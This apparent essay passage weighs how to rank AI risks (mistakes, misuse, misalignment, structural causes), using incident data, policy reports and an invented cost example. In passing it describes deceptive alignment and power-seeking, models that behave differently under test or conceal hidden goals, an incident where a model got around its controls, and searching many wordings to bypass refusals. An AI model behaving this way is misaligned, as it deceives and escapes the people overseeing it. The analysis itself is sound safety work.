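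Governments are not well prepared to control how organisations deploy AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) used public information to assess 24 countries. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for controlling how organisations deploy AI and what permissions they give it, and fewer than 30% had such arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The sample doesn't represent all countries.

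DeepMind could reply that neglect of known precautions calls for regulation and better management, and that mistakes can still rank low in a technical research programme. That reply is strong, but it limits the ranking to technical research, and mistakes may still be a high priority for a regulator, a hospital or a navy.

#### Errors with valid permission

Defences against attackers stop only some mistakes. A password keeps out strangers but doesn't stop a mistaken agent, which usually has the password. The agent at PocketOS used a valid token, and the false report about the Chinese ship arrived through official channels. DeepMind's plan against misalignment covers such cases better because it treats the model as an untrusted insider, limiting its access, logging its actions and monitoring for anything unusual. These measures can catch honest errors as well as deliberate misbehaviour.

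### Objections to the categories

A ranking of categories is useful only if each category contains similar things. Shah and colleagues define misalignment broadly enough to include a lending system that rejects too many applicants from minority groups and an assistant that agrees with whatever the user thinks. But they worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a powerful AI pursues a long-term goal that it knows people don't want and deliberately takes power from them.

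Even there, they are unsure whether training would produce such a long-term goal, which is a necessary step. They rate the chance as anywhere from "very unlikely to plausible", and in April 2025 they had not yet seen it happen. The ranking therefore compares the worst kind of misalignment with mistakes in general, so it doesn't imply that a milder kind, such as a chatbot's flattery, deserves more attention than an error in military intelligence.

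#### Negligence

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger objects to dividing existential risks ("x-risks") from AI into accidents and misuse. He thinks "accident" makes the result sound unforeseeable, while "misuse" suggests a villain who planned it. In his view, almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people would accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. He expects companies to release dangerous systems recklessly unless regulation stops them.

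Rohin Shah, lead author of the DeepMind paper, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To him, "structural" sounds more like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, defended the distinction as a way to explain to newcomers that an AI could kill everyone even if the people who switched it on didn't want that. Krueger accepted that Shah had a good point but maintained that a known side effect is not an accident.

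The argument is partly about the meaning of a word, but it exposes a real gap. DeepMind's definition of a mistake depends on what the AI knew, and leaves out what the people around it knew. A reader's comment on the forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* suggests using a scale from law to describe the people. Applied to an AI assistant that sells railway tickets, it might look like this:

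- Intent. The company builds the assistant to sell tickets that don't exist.
- Oblique intent. The company wants higher sales and knows that the assistant will get them by hiding the cheaper fares.
- Recklessness. The company knows that the assistant sometimes cancels a ticket before it has booked a new one, and releases it anyway.
- Negligence. The company never tests cancellations, although an hour's testing would have revealed the fault.
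- Accident. The railway changes its booking system overnight without telling anyone, and the assistant cancels the wrong tickets.

In the last three cases, the assistant makes a mistake in DeepMind's sense. Better engineering would help in all three, but penalties could discourage only recklessness and negligence by the company. The Uber engineers who switched off emergency braking were arguably reckless, even if the car's software was not malicious.

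#### Structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether the risk would change if one person or system had behaved differently. If it would stay about the same, they look for the cause in the surrounding incentives. Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War, which worked as intended and which nobody misused. Interlocking timetables forced governments to make quick, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilising their armies, and some historians think this contributed to the war.

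*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, co-written by Jess Whittlestone, recommends treating structure as a way of looking at any risk, whereas DeepMind treats structural risk as a separate category. On the paper's view, it makes no sense to ask what share of the danger from AI is structural, because incentives also affect accidents and misuse. DeepMind's own military exception is an example, since competition might lead armed forces to use an AI that makes mistakes.

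### Other ways of ordering the risks

The *International AI Safety Report* groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and doesn't rank malfunctions against the other two. It counts both loss of control and poor reliability as malfunctions. Loss of control means AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. Experts disagree greatly about how likely this is, whereas poor reliability has already caused misdiagnoses and financial losses.

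The report and DeepMind judge mistakes by different standards, so the report can find that current methods don't make AI reliable enough for critical fields while DeepMind claims that ordinary engineering is enough. A hospital may need a system that almost never gives a wrong dose, but wrong doses in one hospital, however many, would not meet DeepMind's standard of significant harm to humanity.

Casper and colleagues organise their research agenda by policy area, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, child safety, mental health and AI agents in the economy. They emphasise three problems that have become more urgent over the past year: growing misuse, the safety of powerful models that anyone can download, and AI that resists oversight. They discuss ordinary agent errors mainly under the economy, where unreliability discourages companies from using agents. Businesses therefore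 have a commercial reason to reduce these errors, which fits DeepMind's view that this work will happen anyway.

They also added societal resilience as a fourth main area of research, because prevention alone had not stopped the growth in incidents. Resilience includes tracking harm, preparing for it and recovering from it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. An emphasis on resilience makes the ranking by cause less important, because a city that can run its water supply by hand is better off whether the control software fails through an error or an attack.

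The World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation, orders its responses by how the harm develops:

- Frequent, fast-spreading harm needs quick containment.
- Harm that accumulates needs long-term monitoring and early adjustment.
- Widespread harm that is hard to reverse needs tests before release, limits set in advance, and a way for people to take over or shut the system down.

It classes AI errors in hospitals, banks or power supplies as critical system risks, together with malicious attacks on the same services. It lists critical system risks, criminal misuse and false information as the three most pressing areas. It therefore ranks mistakes higher than DeepMind does, but it covers all harm, not only severe harm, and leaves out military uses, one of the two settings where DeepMind thinks severe mistakes are most plausible.

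### The case for putting malice first

An attacker can make a rare failure almost certain to occur. Suppose a model refuses a request for dangerous instructions in all but one of every 10,000 wordings. An ordinary user would almost never come across the exception, but an attacker whose software tries 100,000 wordings would find about ten. If the developer blocks those ten, the attacker can search for more. In ordinary use, no one is searching for inputs that cause mistakes, so a mistake with a one in 10,000 chance stays that rare unless conditions change.

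Recent assessments of AI's abilities support this argument. Casper and colleagues report that, for some critical software, new models have increased the number of vulnerabilities found by more than 1,000%. Some models outscore experts with PhDs on certain tests of biological and chemical knowledge that attackers could misuse, and people can consistently get around the models' safeguards. Several developers say they can no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse. The researchers think a major AI-assisted biological attack may be possible within months or years.

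However, being unable to rule out a risk is weaker than having shown it. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that few studies measure how much AI actually helps people develop weapons, because they are expensive and face legal and ethical limits. Most evaluations test a single tool, whereas an attacker might combine several, so they could underestimate or overestimate the risk. Experts also disagree about whether AI mainly makes skilled attackers faster or enables beginners to do what they otherwise couldn't.

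The evidence on cyberattacks is more direct. The World Internet Conference reports that leading models have carried out multi-step attacks on their own in undefended test networks. It also cites a July 2026 OpenAI assessment that the models could not yet complete a whole attack against a well-defended target. Models that find vulnerabilities also help defenders fix them, but this protects users only if the fixes reach them before attackers do.

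Unreliability has held attackers back too. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* describes how, in early 2026, AI agents in cyberattack research issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had already done and failed to recover from simple errors. Fixing these faults makes an agent better at legitimate work such as accounting, but also better at cyberattacks. A developer that improves reliability therefore needs to strengthen protection against misuse at the same time.

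### What incident records can show

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, analysed 499 publicly reported incidents from two human-reviewed databases, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. They included only cases in which generative AI was at fault. Two of the researchers practised together on a tenth of the cases, then classified the rest separately and discussed every disagreement until they agreed.

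The researchers recorded who suffered in each incident, up to two harms, and every failure that contributed. If a report didn't make clear whether harm had occurred, they assumed it had. In one case a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, and the researchers treated the decision as wrong. The table shows some of the failures they counted. One incident can appear in several rows.

| Contributing failure | Incidents | Share of the 499 |
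|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 198 | 40% |
| Problems with how developers collected or used data | 86 | 17% |
| Undisclosed or unwelcome use | 80 | 16% |
| Hallucination | 56 | 11% |
| Professional use without proper checking | 23 | 5% |

Court filings that cite invented cases usually count under both of the last two headings, because the model produced the false citation and the lawyer failed to check it.

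Malicious use was by far the most common failure among the 499 incidents, but these included systems that make images, video and sound, and 219 involved systems that produce text. Many of the malicious cases were deepfakes, such as fake pornography or a false video of a company director asking for money. Hallucination was prevalent for text, while malicious use was the most common failure for every other type of output. The overall figures therefore exaggerate how far malice outweighs error for language models.

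Li and colleagues warn that their data are probably not representative. Journalists like to report deepfakes, while employees who secretly use chatbots at work have reason to hide it. Harm that builds up over years rarely produces a single event that a database can record. The gaps can be large. Damien Charlotin's database held 129 court decisions on AI-invented material by about May 2025, more than twice the 56 hallucination incidents in the whole study. The study's data may have ended a few months earlier, but that could hardly explain the difference.

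An earlier analysis of 639 incidents by Velázquez and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Most of the harm was not malicious, and most of it fell on the people using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the technology, since the earlier study covered all kinds of AI. Part of the difference may also come from the methods, because Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify the incidents.

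The number of reported incidents is growing. The OECD's monitor of news reports recorded about 2,700 incidents and hazards in 2024 and 4,600 in 2025, according to the World Internet Conference. It then recorded more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. The monthly average rose from about 225 to 383 and then to at least 575. Li and colleagues did not use this source, because software selects the entries and its definition of an incident is broader. The count would also rise if journalists wrote more about AI or if more people used it.

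These records provide little evidence about severe harm, which is the subject of DeepMind's ranking. The most serious physical harms among the 499 incidents were five cases involving loss of life. A record without catastrophes is also weak evidence that they are unlikely. Even if the chance of a catastrophe were a constant 63% a year, three years would pass without one about 5% of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05). Incident counts can help a company decide which everyday failures to fix first, but for rare disasters people have to rely on experiments, near misses and arguments about how the harm would happen.

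### Criteria for dividing safety effort

Much of the disagreement about rankings comes from people using different criteria. The table lists seven criteria and the kind of risk that ranks highest under each, based on current evidence.

| Criterion | Risks it puts first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Mistakes and everyday fraud | Both happen constantly |
| Worst case | Misuse and misalignment | A person or system that aims at great harm can look for the weakest point |
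| Adaptation | Misuse, and perhaps misalignment | Attackers change their methods, and a model that recognises tests may behave differently in them |
| Correlation | Any flaw in a widely used model | One fault, or one way around the safeguards, affects every copy |
| Detectability | Plausible errors and hidden goals | Nobody may know about an error, and a misaligned system may conceal what it does |
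| Reversibility | No single category | It depends on the action, since nobody can recall a released pathogen whatever the motive |
| What extra effort buys | Often misuse | Customers already demand fewer mistakes |

The last row is the least certain, but Li and colleagues' results give it some support. Hallucination was the failure that most often harmed the people or organisations using the system. These users can complain or switch to another product, so developers have a reason to reduce it. Malicious use mostly harms people who never chose to use the system, such as deepfake victims. They are not the developer's customers, so public money and regulation can make more difference there. This reasoning doesn't cover every mistake, because the crew of the Chinese ship were not the chatbot's customers either.

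#### An invented example

The following figures are invented. A country faces two risks from AI. Systems that help doctors prescribe drugs make about 2,000 serious mistakes a year. The mistakes are independent of one another, and each costs the country $1 million. There is also a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone uses AI to design and release a pathogen, which would cost the country $500 billion.

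| | Prescribing mistakes | Deliberate pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $2 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Loss in a very bad year | $2.2 billion | $500 billion |

The expected loss, which is the chance of each outcome multiplied by its cost, is four times as high for the mistakes as for the pandemic. But the pandemic's worst case is over 200 times as costly. The worst case matters separately because a country can budget for a $2 billion loss every year but might never recover from a single loss of $500 billion.

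The order also depends on the probability of the attack, which nobody knows well. If it were above 1 in 250, the pandemic would come first by both measures. That threshold is four times the assumed probability, and experts could easily disagree by more than that.

Neither measure shows where the government should spend its next $100 million. If that money would prevent 5% of the prescribing mistakes, it would save $100 million a year. If it would halve the chance of the attack, the expected saving would be $250 million, so the government should spend it on preventing the attack, even though the attack has a smaller expected loss. But if spending the money on better testing could prevent 20% of the mistakes, that would save $400 million and be the better choice.

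When mistakes are correlated, most of this contrast can disappear. Suppose all the prescribing systems use the same model, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a faulty update causes 300,000 mistakes before anyone notices. This adds only $0.3 billion to the expected loss but raises the worst case to about $300 billion. A government that looked only at past years would see 2,000 separate mistakes a year and no sign of this danger.

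### Defences against several kinds of threat

An organisation doesn't have to settle the ranking before it acts, because some defences work against several kinds of threat.

| Defence | Mistakes | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions for agents | Yes | Yes, if an attacker takes over the agent | Yes |
| Checking the effect of an action before it runs | Yes | Yes | Partly, since the system may look for gaps in the check |
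| Delays and separate backups | Yes | Partly, since nobody can take back stolen data | Partly |
| Shared reports of incidents and near misses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training a model to refuse harmful requests | No | Yes | Little |
| Training a model to abstain when unsure | Yes | No | Little |

How a defence is designed determines whether it covers more than one threat. A monitor that looks for signs of malicious intent will miss an honest error, but one that checks whether a command would delete live data can work regardless of why the agent issued it.

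Casper and colleagues list ten principles for managing agents. An agent should have no more access than its task requires, and its actions should be traceable to it. People should be able to audit the agent, understand what it is doing and interrupt it. The others cover testing before deployment, checks during operation, human oversight, stability when several agents interact, and resistance to attack, which is the only principle specifically about adversaries.

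The *International AI Safety Report* lists three features of an agent's surroundings that affect how bad a loss of control could be: how critical the connected systems are, what the agent can reach, and what it has permission to do. These features also largely determine how much damage an ordinary mistake can do, so reducing an agent's access lowers both risks.

The World Internet Conference cites two disclosures from summer 2026 that illustrate the overlap. OpenAI described an incident in which a model got around its controls and affected real infrastructure. Anthropic described three incidents in which people had set up the test environments wrongly, which allowed models to reach outside systems. The causes differed, but a test environment with no working connection to the outside would have helped in every case.

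Some biological defences outside the AI system also protect against both malicious use and mistakes. Laboratories that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences. This would hinder a terrorist and might also stop an AI research system that had designed something harmful by mistake. Cleaner indoor air and drugs that work against many viruses would reduce the damage from an attack, a laboratory error or a natural outbreak.
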